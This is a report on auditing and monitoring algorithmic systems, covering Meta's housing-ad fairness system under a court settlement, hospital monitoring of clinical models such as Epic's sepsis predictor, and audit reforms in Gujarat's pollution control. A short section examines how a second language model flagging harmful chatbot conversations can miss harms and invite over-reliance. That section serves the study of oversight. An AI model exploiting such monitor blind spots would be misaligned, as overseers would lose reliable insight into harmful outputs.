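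Guidehouse therefore tested parts of Meta's process separately, using invented data. For the 2024 report, it created 10 million imaginary users and 10,000 imaginary housing ads and had Meta run them through its software. Meta normally estimates the eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users, so Guidehouse checked whether the sampling was random. Women made up 56.66 per cent of the imaginary audience, of Meta's samples and of Guidehouse's samples. Their counts of users by estimated race differed by no more than about 0.02 per cent in any group.

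The tests showed that privacy noise could lower or raise coverage. In the first report, noise cut coverage at the 5 per cent threshold from 54.2 to 32.9 per cent, partly because many of the imaginary ads had a variance very close to 5 per cent. Meta argued that noise would on average make its results look worse, and so could not be helping it pass. In the 2024 test, however, noise raised coverage slightly, from 53.48 to 54.06 per cent. Guidehouse identified two situations in which noise could make the results look better. One involves ads with very few impressions in some groups, because Meta replaces any negative count with zero. Guidehouse considered this replacement reasonable and concluded that neither situation affected whether Meta had met its targets.

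Noise can also make the figure for a single ad unreliable. Across 30 runs on identical data, one imaginary ad's variance ranged from 3.12 to 14.07 per cent, so it could have passed both thresholds or failed both. These errors matter less in a percentage based on many ads, but an advertiser could not rely on the figure for its own campaign.

Guidehouse also tested a worst case on the real data by assuming that every ad with an unusually small sample or inconsistent counts had failed. Coverage for race at the 10 per cent threshold fell from 83.8 to 83.0 per cent, still above the target of 80.1. In another report, Guidehouse noted that its numbers did not reflect all the housing ads that advertisers had placed in more than one special category.

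These checks make a simple mistake in Meta's calculations unlikely. They do not include buying a real ad and seeing who received it, which could catch an error in the impressions Meta recorded. Guidehouse also received no information about what advertisers paid.

### The same ads with and without the system

Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of ads, with the system switched on for one ad in each pair and off for the other. They switched it on by telling Meta that the ad was for housing. None of the ads was actually for housing, because Meta requires real housing ads to be labelled as such and might have rejected the unlabelled ones.

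They used six ads, one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and financial services, and two for universities. The researchers expected the hair ad to go disproportionately to Black women and the golf ad to White men if the system was off. They tested each ad for differences by race and by sex on three audiences, which gives 36 pairs (6 × 2 × 3). Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

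The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter register, which records race and sex. Each contained 30,000 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Meta tells advertisers the broad location of the people who see an ad, but not their race. For the tests of race, the researchers chose only Black voters from some parts of the state and only White voters from the others, so that location would reveal race.

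The system worked as the settlement intended. It reduced the variance by race from above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs to below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction, because it was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system. This is much better evidence of changed behaviour than Guidehouse's recalculation, because the researchers observed the delivery of real ads and had a comparison for each one.

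However, ads reached 9.82 per cent fewer different people on average when the system was on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02 per cent higher.

The researchers also looked at each group separately in the six pairs that used the hair-product ad. In four pairs, both groups being compared (Black and White users, or women and men) saw less of the ad when the system was on. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it, and the other did not see correspondingly more. Lawyers and philosophers call this "levelling down", meaning that the gap closes because the better-served group loses, and nobody is better off.

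One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that had the system on. This is partly circular, since those ads are bound to be fairly close to their own average. But the estimate has some independent support. Meta could match only some of the voters to accounts, and about 43 per cent of those it matched in the race tests were Black, very near the 42 per cent estimated from delivery.

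The two ads in a pair also went to different people, to stop them from competing with each other, so rival advertisers may have affected one more than the other. The experiment measures the effect of the housing label. The researchers inferred from public statements that this label switches on the system, but it may also change other things about how Meta treats an ad. The costs might be different for a large campaign, a real housing ad or another state.

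Meta's main public page about the system does not reply to the study or discuss the cost to advertisers. Its most recent update dates from December 2023, a year and a half before the study appeared. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), one of the company's lawyers, described the system as a way to make the actual audience "more closely" reflect the eligible one. Later updates reported that the reviewer had verified compliance.

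### How Meta could meet the targets and reach fewer people

Both sets of findings can be correct because the settlement counts impressions and did not set a target for how many people saw an ad. Meta can balance impressions without reaching anyone new. In the earlier example, 1,400 impressions went to women and 600 to men. Cutting the women's number to 733 and leaving the men's unchanged would make the delivery ratios almost exactly 0.55 and 0.45. The variance would fall to about zero, but no additional men would have seen the ad, and total impressions would have dropped by a third.

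Repetition could have a similar effect. If Meta showed the flat ad once each to 550 women and ten times each to 45 men, it would record 550 and 450 impressions and a variance of zero, but more than 12 times as many women as men would know about the flat. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached instead, which would solve this problem. That change would not prevent levelling down unless the settlement also stopped the total from falling.

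Coverage has a different gap, because an ad with a million impressions counts the same as one with 1,000. The final targets let up to 19 per cent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions exceed a 10 per cent variance by race. The researchers examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data on spending and impressions, and found that the largest 19 per cent accounted for 78.9 per cent of all impressions. If housing ads followed the same pattern, Meta could meet the target while leaving nearly four-fifths of impressions outside the limit.

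The agreement permits this, but there is no evidence that Meta did it. Guidehouse's results are slight evidence against it, because coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group that included smaller ones. But 1,000 is a low threshold, and the very largest campaigns could still be outside the limit. Guidehouse already receives the number of impressions for each ad, so it could calculate the share of impressions within the limit without asking Meta for more data.

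A fairer system need not cost this much. In another 36 comparisons, Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the great majority of cases, this reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign using Meta's system, so it also cost less per person. Ordinary landlords could not copy this, because they rarely know their audience's race and Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules stop housing advertisers from choosing an audience by sex. Meta would have to divide the budget itself, using estimates of each person's race more directly than it does now.

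*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) turns the study's findings into a list of minimum standards for lawyers and enforcement agencies. It also points out that the system deals only with race and sex, although the Fair Housing Act also covers disability and national origin. Meta's score would therefore not change if a tenant missed an ad because of a disability.

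### The legal obligation and the reviewer

Meta probably would not have built this system in 2022 without the lawsuit. It is harder to tell how much of the change came from the binding targets and how much from Guidehouse's checks.

In 2023 Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States, which the settlement's targets did not cover. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad with each of the three labels, on three audiences. With the housing label, 43 to 44 per cent of impressions went to Black users. With the job or credit label, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, not much lower than the 60 to 65 per cent without any label. The variance fell below 10 per cent only with the housing label.

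The company, the advertisement and the basic technology were the same, so Meta most likely used looser settings where it had no legal targets to meet. The comparison covered only one ad, which was not for a job or a loan, so other ads might give different results. Still, it is about the closest public evidence to a direct test of a voluntary commitment against a binding one, and the binding one did much better.

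The rising targets probably mattered too. None of Meta's eight coverage figures for early 2023 would have met the final targets. Some of the later rise in coverage may come from the change in which ads counted, but the later targets gave Meta a clear reason to keep improving a system that had already passed its first review.

An earlier settlement shows that a legal obligation does not guarantee this result. In 2019 Meta settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, and limited advertisers' options for targeting housing ads. Sapiezynski and colleagues later tested the Special Ad Audience tool, which finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and, according to Imana and colleagues, found persistent demographic bias. Restricting advertisers' choices does not control what the delivery software learns. The 2022 agreement had more effect, probably because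 it set targets for who actually saw housing ads and required Meta to stop using that tool for them.

This evidence can't separate Guidehouse's effect from that of the targets, because housing ads had both, while job and credit ads had neither. Guidehouse's 2024 report makes six observations about Meta's methods but describes no resulting change to ad delivery. That could mean the review achieved little, or that Meta took more care because it knew someone would check. Comparing housing ads with ads that had binding targets but no reviewer would help distinguish these explanations, but no such ads exist.

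Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent, whereas in some older audit markets a central pool pays the auditors. As in the pymetrics audit, the narrow scope of the work seems a more serious limitation than who paid for it. An independent firm with the same data and instructions would have found the same differences of zero and would not have learned that landlords were paying more to reach fewer people. According to the Justice Department, Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and the court could settle disputes about what that included. This power would not have helped much, because checking a variance target does not require information about advertisers' costs.

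The online lender Upstart had a monitor with a broader task. In 2020 the company agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to have the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model. The firm looked for models that would still predict repayment well but produce smaller racial disparities, and it proposed one. Upstart disputed whether that model was accurate enough for its business, and the disagreement was unresolved when the monitorship ended in 2024.

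The Upstart monitor could therefore examine whether a better system was available, which Guidehouse's assignment did not cover. But it was working under a private agreement, without court-ordered targets like Meta's, and its proposal did not determine what the lender would do. A stronger arrangement would combine a reviewer free to run its own tests and look for alternatives with a rule, agreed in advance, on how much accuracy or money the company must give up for a given reduction in disparity. Without that rule, a company can accept that a fairer model exists and still argue indefinitely about whether it is good enough.

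### After the settlement ended

The reviewer's role and Meta's obligation to meet the targets ended with the settlement's term on 27 June 2026. The public record does not show whether Meta has kept the system running, changed its settings or switched it off.

The public has no coverage figures for the last 22 months of the agreement. The last Guidehouse report on the Justice Department's case page is the fifth, which the firm updated in December 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025. Five more full reporting periods passed between September 2024 and the end of April 2026, and Meta and Guidehouse may have completed those reviews without the department posting them.

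Some of the older restrictions were still in place shortly before the settlement ended. Meta's developer rules, as updated in May 2026, required advertisers to label housing ads and prevented them from choosing an audience by sex or postcode. The rules do not mention the Variance Reduction System. Limits on targeting are a poor substitute for that system because, as experience after 2019 showed, the delivery software can produce a skewed audience even when the advertiser has not selected one.

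Outsiders could find out more by repeating the paired-ad experiment. The original 36 pairs had a total budget of $1,440 (72 ads at $20 each), excluding the researchers' time. If housing ads now produced a variance by race similar to that of unlabelled ads, that would suggest Meta had weakened the system or turned it off. But it could not show whether this was because the targets ended or because the reviewer's role did, since both ended on the same day.

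## Monitoring products in hospitals and other live settings

Meta's reviewer checked the company's figures every four months, and a court could enforce the targets. A monitoring product can check a system every day, but the customer decides what to do about the results. Hospitals are a good place to study the effects of this arrangement, because they record what happens to each patient and their own researchers often publish their findings.

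### How a monitor works

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will come back within 30 days of going home. Each time the model scores a patient, the monitoring software logs the inputs, the score, the time and the model version. The hospital has to wait a month to compare the score with what happened, so the software cannot calculate the accuracy of the latest predictions before then.

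Hospitals never learn whether some of an AI tool's outputs were correct. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes monthly checks on two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of which predicts readmission. The center's records may miss patients who were later admitted to a different hospital, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm. The problem is worse when software takes over a job completely. If an AI system reports chest X-rays without a radiologist, there is no human reading to compare with its report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays the system has reported as normal.

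A useful model can also look less accurate than it is, because staff prevent some of the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, and staff prevent 40 of those cases. Only 20 of the 100 will be recorded as deteriorating, so the model will appear to be right 20 per cent of the time instead of 60. Retraining it on those records would make it underestimate the risk to similar patients without extra care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on medical AI after its development, cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found this kind of feedback.

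Because answers are late or missing, many products watch the inputs instead. A common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category now with the share in a baseline, such as the training data:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose half the patients in the training data were under 65 and half were older, but last month the split was 70/30. The calculation is:

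- Under 65: (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.2 × 0.336 = 0.067
- 65 and over: (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.2 × −0.511 = 0.102

The total PSI is about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large change, so 0.17 would usually prompt someone to investigate. The rule doesn't account for sample size. With ten age bands and only 100 patients in each sample, chance alone would produce an average PSI of nearly 0.2.

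The index measures who the patients are, and contains no information about whether the model's predictions are right. Suppose the model is right for 90 per cent of younger patients and 80 per cent of older ones:

| | Share under 65 | Accuracy, under 65 | Accuracy, 65 and over | Overall accuracy | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 0 |
| More younger patients | 70% | 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.17 |
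| More older patients | 30% | 90% | 80% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Same mix, new treatment for older patients | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% | 0 |

The same alarm goes off whether accuracy rises or falls by two points. In the last case, the model does far worse but no alarm goes off, because the mix of patient ages is the same as before and only the link between age and outcome has changed.

When an alarm goes off, the hospital has to find the cause, because the right repair depends on it. If a laboratory has started reporting a blood test in different units, the hospital should correct the data feed, not the model. If the model still ranks patients correctly but predicts a 20 per cent risk for people whose real risk is 10 per cent, the hospital can recalibrate it by rescaling the scores. Another study in the review, by Chi and colleagues, found that predicted risks could become less accurate while the ranking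 stayed fairly stable. Retraining takes longer and needs data from recent patients with known outcomes. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option only after an investigation. It recommends that departments set warning and stop thresholds in advance, suspend a tool that may be unsafe, and keep a plan for returning to the previous version.

### What American hospitals report

The best national figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association runs with the US government. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI with their electronic patient records in 2024, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. The survey asked those hospitals what share of their models someone had evaluated using local data:

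| Type of evaluation, 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Checks after deployment | 79% | 58% |

Most of the other hospitals answered "don't know" (15 per cent for accuracy, 21 per cent for bias and 18 per cent for checks after deployment), and very few said that they evaluated none of their models. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person does not know whether anybody checks the models for bias, a bad result may not reach someone who can act on it.

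Evaluation seems to be spreading. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63 to 71 per cent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 per cent for bias. A University of Minnesota research brief gives 61 and 44 per cent for 2023. These are close to the 2023 figures for all or most models, so they should be compared with the 71 and 57 per cent for 2024. Comparing them with the 2024 figures of 82 and 74 per cent would exaggerate the improvement.

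Responsibility for evaluating predictive AI is usually shared, with 74 per cent of hospitals naming more than one group. Two-thirds named a committee or task force, 60 per cent named department heads and 41 per cent named IT staff. Several groups may notice more problems than one would, but each may assume that another will act. The survey did not cover which groups could switch a model off.

Independent hospitals monitor their predictive AI much less than hospitals that belong to a larger system. Among hospitals that use predictive AI, 38 per cent of independent ones check all or most of their models after deployment, compared with 62 per cent of those in a system. For accuracy checks, the figures are 41 and 76 per cent, a wider gap than in 2023, when they were 44 and 66 per cent. Critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are mostly remote, also do fewer checks after deployment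 than other hospitals (47 against 61 per cent). These hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI, but those that do often rely on tests done elsewhere.

About half of hospitals responded to the survey, and nobody verified their answers. Hospitals could count anything from a careful study to a single meeting with the vendor's representative as an evaluation. The survey also did not ask what the evaluations found or whether anyone changed a model as a result, so it cannot show whether the evaluations led to any benefit.

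### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, and its sepsis model shows what can happen when customers rely on a developer's figures. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic released the first version of its model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff.

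Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model produced alerts for 18 per cent of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

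Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to identify it and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not clinically meaningful. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

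The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) calculated the AUC in three ways for 77,582 hospital stays. It was 0.87 using every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 using only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 using only those made before staff had ordered any relevant test or treatment. Some decline was likely because the model has less information early on, but with an AUC of 0.47 it did not help identify patients whom doctors had not yet noticed.

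As in the earlier hiring example, a drift monitor would probably have missed this, because the model seems to have been weak from the start. Researchers at a hospital that used the product found the problem by looking up what had happened to the patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems that had begun using it for live alerts. They kept the old version running silently in the background, so both versions scored the same 227,091 hospital visits:

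| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC according to Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The last row uses the alert threshold at which each system catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases. The new version was better at every site, and this time outsiders' results broadly agreed with Epic's. It also did much better on predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with an AUC still between 0.80 and 0.90.

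This is one of the few cases where outside testing found a fault, the developer changed the product, and a re-test on live patients showed an improvement. The new version addresses several of the earlier criticisms, so they plausibly contributed to the redesign. But Epic might have replaced a four-year-old model anyway, and there is no comparison with a similar product that nobody criticised.

The improvement reached patients slowly. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version and that more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. That was nearly three years after the release and four years after the first critical study.

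The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more patients. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, and Wong, Currey and colleagues left out anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. So of every 100 patients with sepsis there, 30 would have had no reliable prediction, and the model would have caught 42 (60 per cent) of the other 70.

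Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts before deciding whether to use it. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A vendor could honestly quote any of these figures, so a buyer comparing two products should check that both products' figures are based on the same definition.

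None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Wong, Currey and colleagues say their study was not designed to assess effects on outcomes such as deaths.

### Too many alerts

At the same four health systems, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of the new model's alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours means staff see fewer of them, but it does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

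The University of Michigan had already paused alerts from the old version in April 2020, after nurses complained. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and during the first wave of COVID-19. In the three weeks after each health system's first case, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The daily total of alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35 per cent.

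The pause is a clear example of a warning leading to a change in a live system, and it came within about a month of the hospital's first COVID-19 patient. But the warning came from nurses rather than a monitoring product. It is also unclear whether patients benefited, because Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

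Software teams can run into the same trouble with alerts about the model itself. Suppose a team tests 50 inputs for drift every day, and each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The team will get a false alarm every two days on average, or about 180 a year. If there are four real faults a year and the monitor catches them all, only about 2 per cent of its alarms will be real. Engineers who ignore the alarms will usually be right, but they will miss the real faults. The team could raise the alert threshold or monitor fewer inputs, but either change could delay the discovery of a real problem. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how many faults its product detects and how many of the product's alerts led customers to find a fault.

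### From an alert to a repair

Very few studies follow an alert through to a repaired model and measure the result. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases of medical and scientific papers up to 28 February 2026, combining terms for AI and healthcare with terms for deployment, monitoring, updating and governance. They found 628 different papers and read 153 in full. Only 18 met their criteria, and 36 were rejected for having no original data. Some of the 18 were about live systems, but none was a prospective trial of monitoring.

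The reviewers considered only peer-reviewed papers in English. They did not systematically search vendors' documents, regulators' databases or hospitals' internal reports, so they may have missed many cases in which a hospital repaired a model. Vendors' case studies might describe some of these repairs, but a vendor has little reason to publish cases in which a customer ignored an alert or a repair failed. A vendor's case study would be more convincing if it gave the model's error rate before and after the repair, and the results over the same period for a similar model without the monitor.

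Two of the 18 studies come closest to covering the whole process. Cook and colleagues monitored how often staff used an imaging system, whether scans reached the right software, and what users complained about. The fixes included changing the rules for routing scans and replacing a model. Thomas and colleagues had consultants check a system's results, investigated the causes of errors, and kept monitoring the system after a software update. These studies show that monitoring can lead to repairs. Neither is a trial, so they cannot show how many of the problems staff would have found and fixed without monitoring.

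The most detailed evidence on automatic retraining comes from a simulation. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital within two weeks, then ran it on later admissions as if it were in use. Their monitor did not need data on who had died, because it looked for changes in the pattern of the model's outputs. It detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, and others when one hospital changed how often it used two blood tests. It did not detect a shift when two hospitals upgraded a different test, which is reassuring if the upgrade did not affect the predictions.

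In the simulation, retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or not at all. This suggests that a drift alarm can be useful despite the weaknesses of input statistics. But the simulation left out most of what makes repairs difficult, such as getting approval and persuading doctors to trust a model that keeps changing. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best retraining settings using the same period in which they measured the benefits, which would make the results look better than a hospital could expect.

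Monitoring may also find nothing wrong. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in Amsterdam that predicts blood culture results. The model's performance stayed stable while the researchers monitored it in real time without showing its output to doctors. This is useful to know before a hospital relies on a model, although the model may behave differently once doctors respond to it.

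Randomised trials of alerts about patients are easy to confuse with trials of monitoring products. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes one involving 598 emergency patients with sepsis. Some received standard care, while for the others a warning appeared in the patient's record and the software automatically notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours with standard care, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. In a Thai trial in the same review, alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent.

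*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of such systems and found that they were associated with a 19 per cent lower risk of death. Other improvements in care made at the same time could explain part of that difference. Even so, the trials show that an alert can change what happens to patients, and in the first trial the alert went to a specific person who could help. The trials did not test whether adding software to monitor the sepsis model for faults would bring any further benefit.

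To test whether a monitoring product changes how AI systems behave, a hospital group could introduce it at its hospitals in random order. Researchers would record how long each fault lasted before someone repaired it, how many patients it affected, and whether the repair worked. They would need to look for faults the same way at every hospital, or hospitals with the product would appear to have more of them. Real faults may be rare, so researchers could also plant some in a copy of a model whose output clinicians don't see, and time the response without putting patients at risk.

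### Monitoring language-model applications

A readmission model makes one prediction per patient, and the hospital eventually learns whether it was right. An assistant that answers patients' questions produces thousands of different sentences, and nobody ever checks most of them. The PSI can still detect a rise in questions about vaccines, for example, but it can't measure whether the answers are correct.

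One solution is to have another language model read the conversations and flag the harmful ones. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and gives harmful advice in 50 of them. If the second model catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations (45) and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest (199), staff will receive 244 flagged conversations a day, of which 18 per cent are harmful. That is about as precise as the newer Epic model, and staff may get just as tired of it. They may also start to accept the second model's judgements without checking them, as many auditors did when Park and colleagues gave them AI agents to help test a shopping assistant.

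The misses are even harder to measure. In this example, five harmful conversations are among the 9,756 that the second model did not flag. Staff reading those at random would find about one for every 1,950 they read. A company that reads only the flagged conversations could see the number of flags fall and conclude that the assistant had improved, when the second model had become worse at spotting harm.

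El Arab and colleagues found no studies that monitored a language model in routine medical use. The two language-model studies in their review were tests before deployment. In one, a radiology model sometimes reached the wrong conclusion after reasoning correctly, so a monitor that checked only the reasoning would have missed the error. In the other, a language model helped doctors diagnose brain scans better on average but also led them to change some correct answers to wrong ones. An average accuracy score would have hidden those errors. To find them, a hospital would need to keep the doctor's original answer as well as the final one.

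## Evidence from older audit markets

Other industries have bought outside assurance for decades, and economists have measured its effects on pollution and workplace injuries. In the most thorough test, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how about half of 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat got their pollution auditors, then measured what the factories emitted (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

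### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's most polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Under the original rules, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The auditor had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and a plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

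Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but the visits and laboratory work for a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement, so its reviews were mostly a formality.

For 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

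- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning. These "back-checks" measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
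- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants kept particles in boiler smoke within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41 per cent did. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. If plants had been aiming to pass narrowly, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too.

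The figures for all pollutants combined are approximately:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as compliant | 29% | 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and firms that did so reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

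About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers arranged a separate survey of pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution (0.30 standard deviations), and the reduction in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives the overall reduction as 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

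However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A rough calculation shows how pollution can fall without making plants compliant. In back-checks of plants whose waste water received no further treatment, one common measure of organic waste averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would bring an average plant down to 148, still almost five times the limit.

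The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, the share was under 10 per cent. The average effect also depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

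### Which reform did the work

The trial introduced the first three changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test them separately and doubted that some would work alone. A plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one even if a central pool paid the fee. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could still invent the readings and keep the extra money.

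The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, relative to plants under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at other such plants, so back-checks may also have had an effect of their own.

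These uncertainties became important when Gujarat adopted only some of the reforms. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which supported the trial, reports that the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. Four years later it still had no on-site back-checks, and officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves. The trial's results do not show what this partial version achieved. India's national rules now also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

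The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so obviously flawed that improving on it proved little, and that the study's real contribution was momentum for a reform officials must already have discussed. That is a fair criticism of the trial as a guide to well-run audit markets. It matters less for AI, where the company under review often chooses and pays the reviewer, as Gujarat's plants did.

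### Safety certificates and factory enforcement

Many safety certificates cover a company's procedures rather than its results. For example, a site could be certified to OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard, by putting the required processes in place. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, compared certified American sites with similar uncertified ones, using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and government injury data.

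The study found that sites seeking certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites, and that certification reduced them further. Total cases fell by an estimated 20 per cent relative to the comparison group, and cases that led to restricted work or a job transfer fell by 24 per cent.

A buyer who ignored how sites differed before certification would overestimate its effect. Suppose certified sites have six injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified sites have ten. If the certified sites had 7.5 before they applied, and the rate at uncertified sites stayed the same, certification reduced injuries by 1.5, or 20 per cent. The other 2.5 of the four-injury difference already existed. Both parts are useful to someone choosing a supplier, but only the reduction of 1.5 is a benefit of certification to workers.

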